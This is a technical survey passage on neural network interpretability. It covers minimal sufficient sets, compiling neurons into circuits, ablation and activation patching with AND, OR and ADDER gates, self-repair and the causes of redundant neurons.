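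*Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) proves that adding the contributions from largest to smallest until the total passes the threshold finds a smallest set of neurons that is enough. If this takes m neurons, the m − 1 largest contributions fall short. No other m − 1 contributions can add up to more, so no smaller set is enough.

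There may be many other minimal sets. For example, five neurons, V, W, X, Y and Z, might contribute 4, 3, 2.5, 2 and 1, with a threshold of 6.

| Minimal sufficient set | Total |
|---|---|
| V, W | 7 |
| V, X | 6.5 |
| V, Y, Z | 7 |
| W, X, Y | 7.5 |
| W, X, Z | 6.5 |

Sorting finds the set {V, W}. The answer does not depend on V, because the other four neurons still contribute 8.5 without it, but a reader who saw only this set might conclude otherwise. No neuron belongs to all five sets, so removing any single neuron would leave the answer unchanged.

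The size of the smallest set is more informative than its members, because it shows whether one neuron is enough. The number of minimal sets gives some idea of how much choice there is. If ten neurons are active, all contribute equally and any five are enough, there are 252 minimal sets, and the choice of which one to report is arbitrary.

The number of minimal sets can be much larger in practice. Marques-Silva and colleagues trained 37 naive Bayes classifiers, which add up weights of evidence as if the cues were independent. They found an average of about 29,000 minimal sets per input, even though they stopped counting at a million. They summarised the sets by counting how often each feature appeared.

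*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) calls these sets "sufficient reasons" and notes that one decision can have a very large number of them. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) adds that a reason may be too large to understand when there are many variables, and that a method that ignores constraints between the variables can miss some reasons. Overlapping neurons are subject to such constraints. If two of them always respond together, a method that lets one drop to zero while the other stays active accounts for a case that never happens.

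Negative coefficients make the sets larger, as an experiment on images shows. In *OPTIMUS-Prime*, Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026) looked for minimal sufficient sets among the 512 neurons before the last step of a classifier for cats, dogs and birds. The sets contained about 354 neurons on average with their most careful search, and about 434 when they tried removing neurons in numerical order. Even the smaller figure is more than two thirds of the layer, which is too many for a useful summary. The sets are this large partly because they must guarantee the answer even when the neurons outside them take the values worst for it.

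Hoarau and colleagues also needed activations with an upper limit, so they used a function that keeps every activation between 0 and 1. ReLU has no upper limit, but in the 2-SAT network this doesn't affect SAT answers, because no evaluating neuron can lower the total. For an UNSAT answer, any neuron left out of the set could in principle rise enough to change the answer, so the only sufficient set would contain all 34.

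Sorting works because each neuron adds its own separate amount to the score. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) finds that smallest sufficient sets are also practical to compute for networks that process each input feature separately and add the results. But *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) proves that the problem becomes intractable in general once features can interact, even if each interaction involves only a few features. The fewest neurons that guarantee a SAT answer are therefore easy to find, but the fewest parts of the formula that guarantee one may be very hard to find, because each evaluating neuron responds to combinations of clauses.

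### Compiling neurons into circuits

A neuron can also be translated exactly into a Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT operations. According to *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023), this requires inputs of 0 or 1 and a step activation, which outputs 1 if the sum reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't.

*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a neuron that is true when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52. If C is 0, either A or B is enough. If C is 1, both are needed. The circuit is therefore "(NOT C AND (A OR B)) OR (C AND A AND B)". This is equivalent to a counting rule, since it is true exactly when at least two of A, B and NOT C are true.

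For larger neurons, Shi and colleagues use decision diagrams. A decision diagram checks the inputs one at a time, like a decision tree, but its branches can merge again. For "at least 5 of 34", only the number of true neurons so far matters, so paths with the same count after the same number of checks can merge. Each of the five counts from 0 to 4 can occur at 30 different points before the answer is settled, which gives 150 nodes instead of 278,256 terms.

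With unequal weights, the diagram has to track the running total, and fewer paths merge. The general upper bound on its size for n inputs grows in proportion to 2^(n/2), which is 131,072 for n = 34. If the weights and threshold are whole numbers, the diagram's size grows at most in proportion to n times the sum of their absolute values. Shi and colleagues therefore suggest rounding the weights to a fixed number of digits, which let them compile neurons with hundreds of inputs instead of dozens.

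Compilation can still fail. *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width* (2025) notes that some weighted sums need diagrams of exponential size. When Marques-Silva and colleagues tried an existing compiler on their 37 classifiers, it compiled only nine within two hours and the available memory. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) describes a method that produces small diagrams when the sum's totals stay well away from the threshold (a large margin).

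A compiled circuit is useful because a program can use it to answer questions about all possible inputs. For example, the program can calculate how many inputs would have to flip to change an answer. If the rule is "at least 5 of 34" and seven neurons are true, three would have to switch off. This number directly measures how much spare evidence the layer has.

Two papers avoid the translation problem by using on-off logic from the start. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) learns a circuit of ORs of ANDs, then converts it into a ReLU network that gives identical answers on all inputs of 0 and 1. Even in that network, groups of neurons have a logical meaning but single neurons need not. *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026) trains a network of on-off threshold units to multiply. The resulting circuit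 has nine units, one more than the minimum an exact search found using the same kinds of operation.

### Length and accuracy compared

The table compares the formats for 34 neurons that contribute equal amounts when they are on, five of which are needed for a yes.

| Format | Length | Accuracy for on-off neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Plain OR | 34 conditions | wrong when one to four neurons are on |
| OR of ANDs | 278,256 terms of five conditions | exact |
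| Counting rule | one line | exact |
| Decision diagram | 150 nodes | exact |
| Minimal sufficient set | five neurons | exact, but explains only one answer |
| Weighted sum | 34 coefficients and a threshold | exact |

The plain OR's errors may matter more than a count of patterns suggests. Only 52,955 of the roughly 17 billion on-off patterns have between one and four neurons on, but real inputs don't produce all patterns equally often. If a layer's neurons are specialised and few respond to any one input, most of the inputs that should get a yes or a close no could fall among those 52,955.

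When activations are graded, only the weighted sum remains exact for the whole layer. It needs 35 numbers, but a reader can't tell from the coefficients which combinations of neurons occur. For a layer like the one in the 2-SAT network, a counting rule with a few groups is probably the best short description, provided someone also reports how often its result differs from the weighted sum's.

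## What do removal experiments show when one neuron would be enough?

Removing one neuron shows whether the answer depends on it while everything else stays active, but not whether that neuron would be enough alone. If either of two neurons is enough, removing just one changes nothing, so both look useless when tested separately. To find such neurons, researchers have to remove several together or restore one alone, and there are soon too many combinations to test.

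### Removing one neuron at a time

Ablation means removing a component, or replacing its output with a neutral value, to see what changes. Setting a ReLU neuron's activation to zero removes its contribution from the total. The table shows the effect of doing this in the three earlier cases, with a threshold of 6.

| Contributions | Total | After removing one | After removing two | How each neuron looks if we remove only one |
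|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 7 | 14 (yes) | 7 (yes) | 0 (no) | useless |
| 4 and 4 | 8 (yes) | 4 (no) | 0 (no) | essential |
| 3.5, 3.5 and 3.5 | 10.5 (yes) | 7 (yes) | 3.5 (no) | useless |

Removal makes the strongest neurons in the table look useless and the weaker pair look essential. Removing a neuron turns a yes into a no only if its contribution is at least as large as the surplus, the amount by which the total exceeds the threshold. The surplus is 8 for the strongest neurons and 2 for the weaker pair. By contrast, a neuron is enough alone only if its contribution exceeds the threshold.

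When the surplus is small, even a very weak neuron looks essential. Contributions of 5.9 and 0.2 add up to 6.1, and removing either one changes the answer.

For neurons in the last layer, recording the score instead of the answer avoids the problem. Removing a neuron that contributes 7 lowers the score by 7, whatever the other neurons do. But we already know that number from the neuron's activation and output coefficient, so we learn nothing new from the experiment.

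Probabilities fall in between. If the score is the difference between two logits, the first case starts with a score of 14 − 6 = 8, or a 99.97% probability of yes. Removing one neuron lowers this to 73%, and removing both lowers it to 0.2%. Although the two neurons are identical, the second removal lowers the probability almost three times as much as the first.

The choice of neutral value matters too. Some researchers replace an activation with its average over many inputs. Suppose each neuron in the 4-and-4 case contributes 2.5 on average. Replacing one with its average leaves a total of 6.5, so the answer stays yes and the neuron now looks useless. Zero is a natural choice for a ReLU neuron because the neuron outputs zero when it is off, but zero has no special meaning for many other components.

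### Breaking a working run and restoring a broken one

A more controlled experiment copies activations from one run of the network into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two ways to do this. Both start with two similar inputs that should get different answers, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". One input is called clean and the other corrupted.

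- Noising runs the network on the clean input but gives one part the activation it had on the corrupted input. If the answer breaks, the part was necessary.
- Denoising runs the network on the corrupted input but gives one part the activation it had on the clean input. If the clean answer returns, the part was sufficient.

For the 2-SAT network, the clean input could be a satisfiable formula, and the corrupted input could be the same formula with one clause changed to make it unsatisfiable. The next table covers the case where every neuron contributes zero on the corrupted input and the threshold is 6 for both inputs.

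| Clean contributions | Noising one neuron | Denoising one neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 7 (OR) | total 7, still yes | total 7, changes to yes |
| 4 and 4 (AND) | total 4, changes to no | total 4, still no |
| 3.5, 3.5 and 3.5 (any two) | total 7, still yes | total 3.5, still no |

Denoising detects both neurons of the OR, and noising detects both neurons of the AND, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain for gates in general. Neither experiment detects any of the three neurons in the third case.

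Changing one neuron at a time also has no effect under most counting rules. If all n neurons are on and the answer requires at least k of them, noising a single neuron changes the answer only when k = n, and denoising a single neuron changes it only when k = 1. For "at least 5 of 34" with all 34 on, we would have to noise 30 neurons together or denoise five together. Overlapping neurons with moderate activations tend to produce such rules, so they are especially hard to find by testing one at a time.

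Denoising comes close to measuring how often one evaluating neuron is enough in the 2-SAT network. The only difference is that the threshold would come from the unsatisfiable formula, which matters because attention's effect on the logit varies between formulas.

In deeper networks, a neuron can be "sufficient" to restore an answer and still depend on earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Denoising the later neuron restores the answer even though the head is also necessary, because the neuron's clean activation already includes the information the head copied.

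### AND, OR and ADDER gates in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues use noising and denoising together to sort the connections, or edges, inside GPT-2 small. Each edge carries the output of one component to another. The components are attention heads and whole MLP layers, so the results don't show how single neurons within a layer combine.

They define three gates by how a receiving component B depends on the components A₁ and A₂ that feed into it:

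- In an AND gate, B affects the output only if both inputs are present.
- In an OR gate, B has its full effect if at least one input is present.
- In an ADDER gate, each input adds its own share, and removing either one reduces B's effect.

The toy model builds AND, OR and ADDER gates by applying ReLU to a sum x of two inputs. For the AND and OR gates, each input adds 1 to x. ReLU(x − 1) is an AND because it stays at 0 until both inputs are present. 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is an OR because it reaches 1 with the first input and the second adds nothing. For the ADDER, the inputs add 1 and 1.5, and the output is ReLU(x).

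By these definitions, the last layer of the 2-SAT network is an ADDER if we measure the logit, because every evaluating neuron adds its own amount to it. The layer can look like an OR or an AND only if we record just the network's answer.

Chen and colleagues derive that noising and denoising both find every edge of ADDER gates, but only noising finds every edge of AND gates and only denoising finds every edge of OR gates.

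Some search methods find only part of an OR gate because they noise edges one after another and leave out any that make no difference. In the 7-and-7 case, removing the first neuron doesn't change the answer, so such a search leaves it out. Removing the second with the first still gone does change the answer, so the search keeps the second. Testing them in the opposite order would keep the first instead.

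The second corollary is about circuits, the parts of a network that researchers select to explain a behaviour. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's output without the rest of the model, and complete if removing it destroys the behaviour. The smallest faithful circuit needs every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate, while the smallest complete circuit needs every OR and ADDER edge but only one from each AND gate. In the 7-and-7 case, either neuron alone is a faithful circuit but not a complete one, because if you remove it, the other neuron still produces a yes.

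Chen and colleagues separate the gates by searching once with noising and once with denoising. They label edges found only by noising as AND, edges found only by denoising as OR, and edges found by both as ADDER. The two searches must select similar numbers of edges, because if noising selects far more, some ADDER edges are found only by noising and are mislabeled as AND.

They checked the labels on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". For each receiving component, they removed one or two edges at random, repeated this 30 times, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed.

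| Label | Effect of removing edges |
|---|---|
| AND | about the same for one edge as for two |
| OR | little effect from one edge |
| ADDER | much larger for two edges than for one |

The OR result is the least informative of these, because an edge gets the OR label partly for having little effect when removed alone. The AND and ADDER results are stronger tests, because the searches did not select edges by comparing one removal with two.

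Nearly all the OR gates joined components with the same function, which suggests that they back each other up. AND gates usually joined components with different functions. For example, an induction head, which continues patterns from earlier in the text, needed input from both a head that detects repeated words and one that passes along the previous word. These observations come from one task and one search method.

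ADDER gates contributed far more to the output than AND or OR gates, so the most influential connections in these circuits have additive rather than redundant effects.

Removing a combined circuit did more damage than removing one of the same size found by noising alone, as the second corollary predicts. But the combined circuits were no better at reproducing the model's output. Chen and colleagues therefore describe their contribution as mainly theoretical and acknowledge that a direct advantage over existing circuits is difficult to show.

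### Two rocks and one bottle

Philosophers met the same problem in theories of causation. According to a common account, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies a standard counterexample to neural networks. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle breaks. Either rock alone would have broken it, so by this account neither rock caused the break.

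An effect is overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient by itself. Mueller warns that ablation studies will systematically miss such causes, and that the omissions may be biased. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, researchers will overlook those kinds more often.

One objection is that effects in a network are graded, so every component should make some measurable difference. Mueller partly agrees, noting that effects often add up and that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. But researchers usually keep only the components whose effect exceeds a cut-off, so each graded measurement still becomes a yes-or-no decision.

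Mueller recommends activating components that are off as well as ablating those that are on, and using varied data. Two neurons can look interchangeable on a narrow set of inputs even though they respond to different things. In the 2-SAT network, a neuron that tests the assignment TFFFF and one that tests TFFFT would look redundant on formulas that both assignments satisfy, but not on formulas that only one satisfies.

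### Many explanations for one small network

If either of two parts is enough, a circuit can contain either one, so the explanation is not unique. By the second corollary above, a model with ten OR gates of two edges each has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 smallest faithful circuits.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations for a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network computes exclusive or (XOR) and has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible part of it by itself and found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates that matched the activations, and found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

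They also worked in the other direction, starting with two logical procedures for exclusive or and looking for neurons that could carry out the intermediate steps. They accepted a match only if changing a step in the procedure always had the same effect as changing the corresponding neurons. Even so, 159 matches passed this test, with some for each procedure.

In additional networks trained on simple logic functions, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five. No network had only one labelled circuit. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions.

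Redundancy can explain some of this variety, but not all of it, because a single circuit also had hundreds of labellings. These networks are tiny, and searching a large one exhaustively is impossible. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

A faithful circuit can therefore show one way part of a network could produce the answer. To claim it is the only way, researchers also have to rule out the alternatives.

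### Errors that a redundant neuron can hide

Redundancy can also let a wrong description pass its tests. Palumbo and colleagues point this out when they extend their four axioms from a chain of steps to networks with parallel branches. Suppose two parallel components do the same job and the description is wrong about both. If the tests replace one component at a time, the other still supplies the right information and the answer doesn't change.

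This can fail completely, as in the 7-and-7 case. Suppose that, according to a description, both neurons are false on an input where each contributes 7.

| Neurons replaced by the description | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | 14 | yes |
| first only | 7 | yes |
| second only | 7 | yes |
| both | 0 | no |

The description is wrong about every neuron, but the tests that replace only one neuron find no errors.

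One solution is to replace all the redundant components together. Palumbo and colleagues' test of the 2-SAT network does this by replacing the activations of all 34 evaluating neurons at once. However, such a test can't check each neuron separately.

Their more general proposal is simultaneous replacement. An experimenter would take every possible set of components, replace the whole set with the description, and check that the values elsewhere in the network still match the description. They call this version preliminary and say it can't yet be evaluated efficiently. If each of the 34 evaluating neurons were a separate component, there would be 2³⁴ sets, or about 17 billion.

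### When later parts react to the damage

In the 7-and-7 case, the second neuron contributes 7 both before and after we remove the first. This is passive redundancy, the only kind possible within a single layer, because neurons in the same layer don't receive each other's activations. In the 2-SAT network, only linear steps follow the evaluating neurons, so no later step can compensate for their removal either.

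In a deeper network, later parts receive the outputs of earlier ones, so their own outputs may change after a removal. When this change makes up for some of the damage, researchers call it self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which removing one attention layer caused another to compensate, even though the models were trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training.

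In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replace an attention head's output with its output on unrelated text and record how much the correct word's logit falls. They measure self-repair by comparing this drop with the head's direct effect, which is what its original output adds to the logit without passing through later components. If the direct effect is 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, later components have made up for 0.3.

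Removal experiments found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the logit rose after the removal. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, but note that backups typically replace only part of what was lost, about 70% in the Hydra experiments. The remaining 30% is often large enough to detect.

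Some self-repair comes from layer normalisation, which divides the final vector by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the vector smaller, so the remaining values are divided by a smaller number and end up larger. For example, suppose the correct word's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the removal makes the remaining values 2% larger. The logit becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of the self-repair of direct effects.

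They also found neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and cancel less when the head is gone. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of opposition explains self-repair more generally. They study how language models judge statements true or false. They vary the strength of the signal from the one or two neurons most responsible for the verdict, rather than simply removing those neurons. A strength of 1 is normal, 0 removes the difference between true and false statements, and −1 reverses it.

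Researchers vary the strength of a signal and measure how much a later component supports the classifier's decision at each strength. The relation is roughly linear, E = a + gλ, where λ is the signal strength and a and g are constants for that component. With invented values of a = 1 and g = −2, the component contributes −1 normally (λ = 1), 1 when λ = 0 and 3 when λ = −1. The component follows the same rule at every strength, so its increased support when the signal is removed or reversed is not a special response to the damage.

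Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at strengths of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at ½ and −½ fairly well. A backup that switched on only after a certain amount of damage would not follow a line. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten attention heads that could be tested fitted the rule, all with negative slopes.

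This is good evidence against a special emergency mechanism in the cases studied, but most of it comes from one kind of question with a one-word answer. Also, the relationship is linear only within the normal range of activations.

One can tell passive redundancy from self-repair by recording what the remaining parts contribute before and after a removal. If their contributions stay the same, the redundancy is passive.

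### The cost of better experiments

Joint ablation removes several parts together, which reveals backups that single removals miss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports an example from GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. The model normally preferred the right name by a margin of 2.57. Removing the three main heads lowered the margin by only 0.28, but removing all eleven heads, the main three and their backups, lowered it by 1.30. The effects of removing the eleven heads one at a time add up to 0.67, about half as much.

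For an OR, we expect the joint effect of removing two neurons to be larger than the sum of their separate effects. For an AND, the joint effect is smaller than the sum, because the first removal already does all the damage. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) cites an earlier companion study by Kendiukhov of a model trained on biological cells, in which the joint effect was smaller than the sum for all 20 pairs of related features, with a median ratio of 0.74. The 2026 paper tested eight groups of three features and reports even more redundancy, but a joint effect smaller than the sum doesn't show that one feature could replace another.

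Testing every combination quickly becomes expensive. The table gives the number of runs needed for one formula and the 34 evaluating neurons.

| Experiment | Runs |
|---|---|
| Remove or restore each neuron alone | 34 each |
| Remove every pair | 561 |
| Remove every group of three | 5,984 |
| Remove every possible set | about 17 billion |

At a million runs per second, the last experiment would take nearly five hours for one formula and more than five years for 10,000 formulas.

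An approach that takes less computation is to remove the circuit already found and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for circuits that handle the difference between living and non-living things, and found no strong, compact backup. According to the paper, a backup could still exist if it were spread over many connections.

Denoising costs no more than single removal and finds every neuron that is enough alone, but it misses neurons that have to act together.

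Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide the credit for an answer among all the neurons. They are calculated by switching the neurons on one at a time, in every possible order. If the coefficients are all positive, exactly one neuron in each order changes the answer from no to yes, and a neuron's credit is the share of orders in which it does so. Each neuron gets half the credit in both the 7-and-7 case, where the first neuron switched on always changes the answer, and the 4-and-4 case, where the second always does. The three neurons at 3.5 get a third each.

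Every useful neuron gets some credit, which is an improvement on single removal. But the OR and the AND produce the same credits, and swapping every AND and OR in a larger rule also leaves the credits unchanged. For example, "A OR (B AND C)" and "A AND (B OR C)" both give A two thirds of the credit and B and C a sixth each.

Exact Shapley values can also require all 17 billion runs, but they can be estimated by sampling random orders. With 1,000 orders, which take at most 34,000 runs, each estimated credit would usually be within about 0.03 of the true value.

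In the last layer of the 2-SAT network, the neurons' contributions add up, so a single run gives every number needed to predict the effect of any removal. Two counts then distinguish the three cases.

| Contributions | Fewest neurons that are enough | Fewest removals that change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 and 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3.5, 3.5 and 3.5 | 2 | 2 |

The first count is the size of the smallest sufficient set. The second is the number of contributions you have to subtract from the full total, largest first, to bring it to the threshold or below.

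## Why does training produce neurons that overlap?

Training may produce overlapping neurons for three reasons. A penalty on large weights can be the same for one neuron as for two copies that share its work, so it doesn't remove the second copy. Neurons that make different mistakes are more accurate together than alone. Several imperfect detectors may also be easier to learn than one perfect detector. Experiments on other networks give some support for each reason, but Palumbo and colleagues don't report testing any of them on the 2-SAT transformer.

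### What a copy costs

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Designers often add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which discourages large weights.

Let a ReLU neuron have a positive output weight a, and let w be the length of its vector of incoming weights, including the bias (the square root of the sum of their squares). Its penalty is ½(w² + a²). Doubling all the incoming weights doubles the activation, and halving the output weight then restores the original contribution. So for a given direction of the incoming weights, the neuron's effect depends only on the product s = aw, which we call its strength.

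Because (w − a)² is never negative, ½(w² + a²) is at least aw, with equality when w = a. The smallest possible penalty for a neuron of strength s = aw is therefore s.

Two copies can replace the neuron if their incoming weights point in the same direction as the original's and their strengths add up to s. Together they contribute the same amount as the original on every input, and their total penalty is also s.

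| Arrangement | Combined effect | Lowest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron of strength 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two copies of strength 2 | 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Copies of strength 3 and 1 | 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Copies of strength 7 and 3 that push in opposite directions | 4 | 7 + 3 = 10 |

A neuron can be split into copies that push the same way without changing the penalty, but copies that cancel each other increase it. The penalty stays equal after a split only if it covers both the input and output weights. If it covered only the output weights, replacing one neuron of output weight 4 with two copies of output weight 2 would halve the penalty, from 4² = 16 to 2² + 2² = 8.

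A squared penalty favours merging near-copies, which are neurons that are active on exactly the same inputs but have incoming weights pointing in different directions. A single neuron can replace two near-copies by using the sum of their weights, and that sum is shorter than their separate lengths added together. Two neurons of strength 2 with perpendicular weights have a total penalty of 4, while the merged neuron has a penalty of √8, or about 2.8. A single neuron can't replace two that overlap only in part, because some inputs activate only one of them.

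### Weight decay in the 2-SAT transformer

Palumbo and colleagues trained their network with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Adam divides each weight's gradient (the direction and rate at which the loss changes) by its typical recent size, so it would also rescale the effect of a squared penalty included in the loss. AdamW instead shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each update, which is 0.1% with their learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1. The tie between one neuron and two copies needn't hold under this rule.

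The layer's 512 neurons were enough for 16 per assignment, but training left 477 of them with output coefficients below one millionth. There are only 34 evaluating neurons for 32 assignments, so most of the overlap in the published lists must come from neurons that respond to several assignments.

Shrinkage alone probably didn't bring the output coefficients of the other 477 neurons so close to zero. Palumbo and colleagues describe 1,000 passes through the data with full-batch training, which normally means one update per pass. Over 1,000 updates, a weight that nothing else affected would shrink to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, of its starting value. An output coefficient combines two tables of weights, so it would shrink to about 14% if both tables shrank at that rate. Unless there were many more updates, something else must have pushed the coefficients that close to zero.

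### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose k neurons detect the same thing, and each one's activation equals the right value plus an error with variance σ². If the errors are independent, their sum has variance kσ². Averaging divides the sum by k and its variance by k², which leaves σ²/k. The average of four neurons therefore has a quarter of the variance of a single neuron, and half the typical error.

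For example, suppose the correct value is either 0 or 1, the cut-off is 0.5, and each neuron's error is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. One neuron falls on the wrong side of the cut-off about 16% of the time, while the average of four falls on the wrong side about 2% of the time.

If k errors each have variance σ² and each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ² × (1/k + (1 − 1/k)ρ). This approaches ρσ² as k grows, so when the errors are positively correlated, increasing k soon brings little further benefit.

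| Neurons averaged | Variance if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.5 | If ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | σ² | σ² |
| 4 | 0.25σ² | 0.63σ² | σ² |
| 16 | 0.06σ² | 0.53σ² | σ² |

Exact copies make the same errors (ρ = 1), so averaging them doesn't reduce error. The averaging argument therefore explains only inexact copies, while the penalty argument applies to exact ones.

Belfiore, Bennequin and Giraud (2021), in *Logical Information Cells I*, suggest averaging as an explanation for repeated neurons. Their networks classified coloured bars as separate, partly overlapping or one inside the other. In networks with three hidden layers, most neurons in the last hidden layer behaved like logical statements, and several were almost identical. Earlier layers had no such repetition. They compare the repeated neurons to independent measurements and argue that a message is more likely to be true if many neurons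 repeat it. But neurons that are almost identical probably make almost identical mistakes, in which case repetition adds little evidence.

### Clones in wide image classifiers

The best evidence for averaging comes from image classifiers. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) kept a random set of neurons in the last hidden layer, set the rest to zero and measured the error without retraining. They repeated this with 500 random sets of each size.

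| Task | Neurons in the layer | Neurons needed for almost no training errors |
|---|---|---|
| Odd or even handwritten digits | 512 | about 50 |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR10) | 512 | about 100 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR100) | 1,024 | about 200 |

Doimo and colleagues call a set at least this large a clone, because it can replace the whole layer. They compared the clones' test error with that of an ensemble, which averages the outputs of 20 separately trained networks. The gap shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of neurons, so a set four times as large had about half the gap. Averaging independent errors would produce this pattern.

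In a more direct check, they predicted the full layer's activations using only weighted sums of a clone's activations. The predictions were almost perfect, and the small remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated. The 2025 thesis *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* restates the conclusion that a wide network "implicitly averages" over its clones.

Clones appeared only when the network reached zero error on its training data and was trained with weight decay. Without weight decay, the same architecture's prediction errors stayed correlated throughout training. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, a network with 8,192 neurons in its last hidden layer still got about 8% of the training images wrong, and Doimo and colleagues found no clones in it.

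A clone contains dozens or hundreds of neurons, so these results show redundancy between groups without showing that any two neurons do the same job. The 2-SAT transformer has only 34 useful neurons, and if only a random half of them were kept, there would probably be some assignments that no neuron detects.

### Redundancy grows with width

Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, asked how overlap changes as networks get wider. They trained image classifiers and some smaller networks at widths from a quarter of the standard size to four times that size, and counted two kinds of neuron:

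- Prunable neurons are those one can delete with little effect. Casper and colleagues deleted neurons at random and estimated how many could go before 20% of the answers changed.
- Redundant neurons, in their stricter sense, have activations that are weighted sums of other neurons' activations. They allowed 5% of the variation to remain unexplained.

Doubling the width usually more than doubled the number of neurons of each kind, with one exception for each. The number of other neurons also grew, but more slowly.

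One kind can occur without the other. For example, we can duplicate every neuron in a layer and replace an output weight of 4 with two large weights of opposite sign, such as 7 and −3. Every neuron is then redundant, but deleting one changes the output a lot. As the earlier table shows, a squared penalty would discourage this arrangement.

Casper and colleagues also trained networks on images with random labels, which can only be memorised. The number of redundant neurons still grew faster than the networks' width. So redundancy can't just be a sign that a network has found real patterns in its data. The variance of the starting weights also affected whether wider networks gained more prunable neurons or more redundant ones.

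Weight decay had only a modest effect in Casper and colleagues' experiments, whereas Doimo and colleagues found no clones without it. These results are compatible because the measures differ. Casper and colleagues counted the independent activation patterns in a layer, while Doimo and colleagues required clones to be groups of neurons that each classify accurately and make independent errors. A layer can have few independent patterns without splitting into such groups.

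### Imperfect detectors are easier to find

Palumbo and colleagues' recipe for testing one assignment exactly uses extreme weights, with an infinite penalty for each false clause. With unlimited weights, the four attention heads in the second block could let one neuron test several assignments exactly. To test k assignments, the neuron would have a constant of k, and each head would subtract 1 if its assignment failed. The neuron would stay active as long as at least one assignment passed.

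Real weights are finite, and weight decay keeps shrinking them, so a trained neuron probably only approximates such a test, and other neurons have to correct its errors. This explanation is consistent with the finding that every evaluating neuron is too weakly active on at least one formula it should respond to, but the finding doesn't establish the cause.

A theoretical paper, *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (2026), describes how imperfect detectors can arise early in training. By chance, some neurons start with weights and biases in a useful range. The first stage of training turns them into counters, whose activation depends mainly on how many literals in a particular set are true. The proof then uses these counters to approximate ANDs. Useful neurons are rare, so the proof assumes a layer wide enough to contain some. A counter is a partial detector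 for an AND of four literals because it also responds, less strongly, when only three are true.

### Does each neuron learn one term?

Researchers have also studied networks that learn ORs of ANDs that are simpler than the 2-SAT procedure. In these networks, it is easy to see whether each neuron matches a single AND (called a term).

Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson (2022), in *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs*, studied formulas in which no variable appears twice, such as (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄). They trained convex networks on examples drawn evenly from all possible inputs. Training produced compact networks whose neurons aligned with the formula's terms, although many other networks would have made no training errors.

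Bronstein and colleagues also proved part of the reason. Earlier results link long training by gradient descent to solutions that fit the data with the smallest possible weights. They showed that networks that memorise training examples don't satisfy the conditions for such a solution, and that the best solutions are exactly those aligned with the terms. These solutions can still contain redundant neurons, because several neurons can align with the same term.

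In *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) use two-layer networks with discrete weights, designed so that each network corresponds exactly to one OR of ANDs. They train these networks with a random search instead of gradient descent, and interpretable features emerge there too.

### One feature, several neurons

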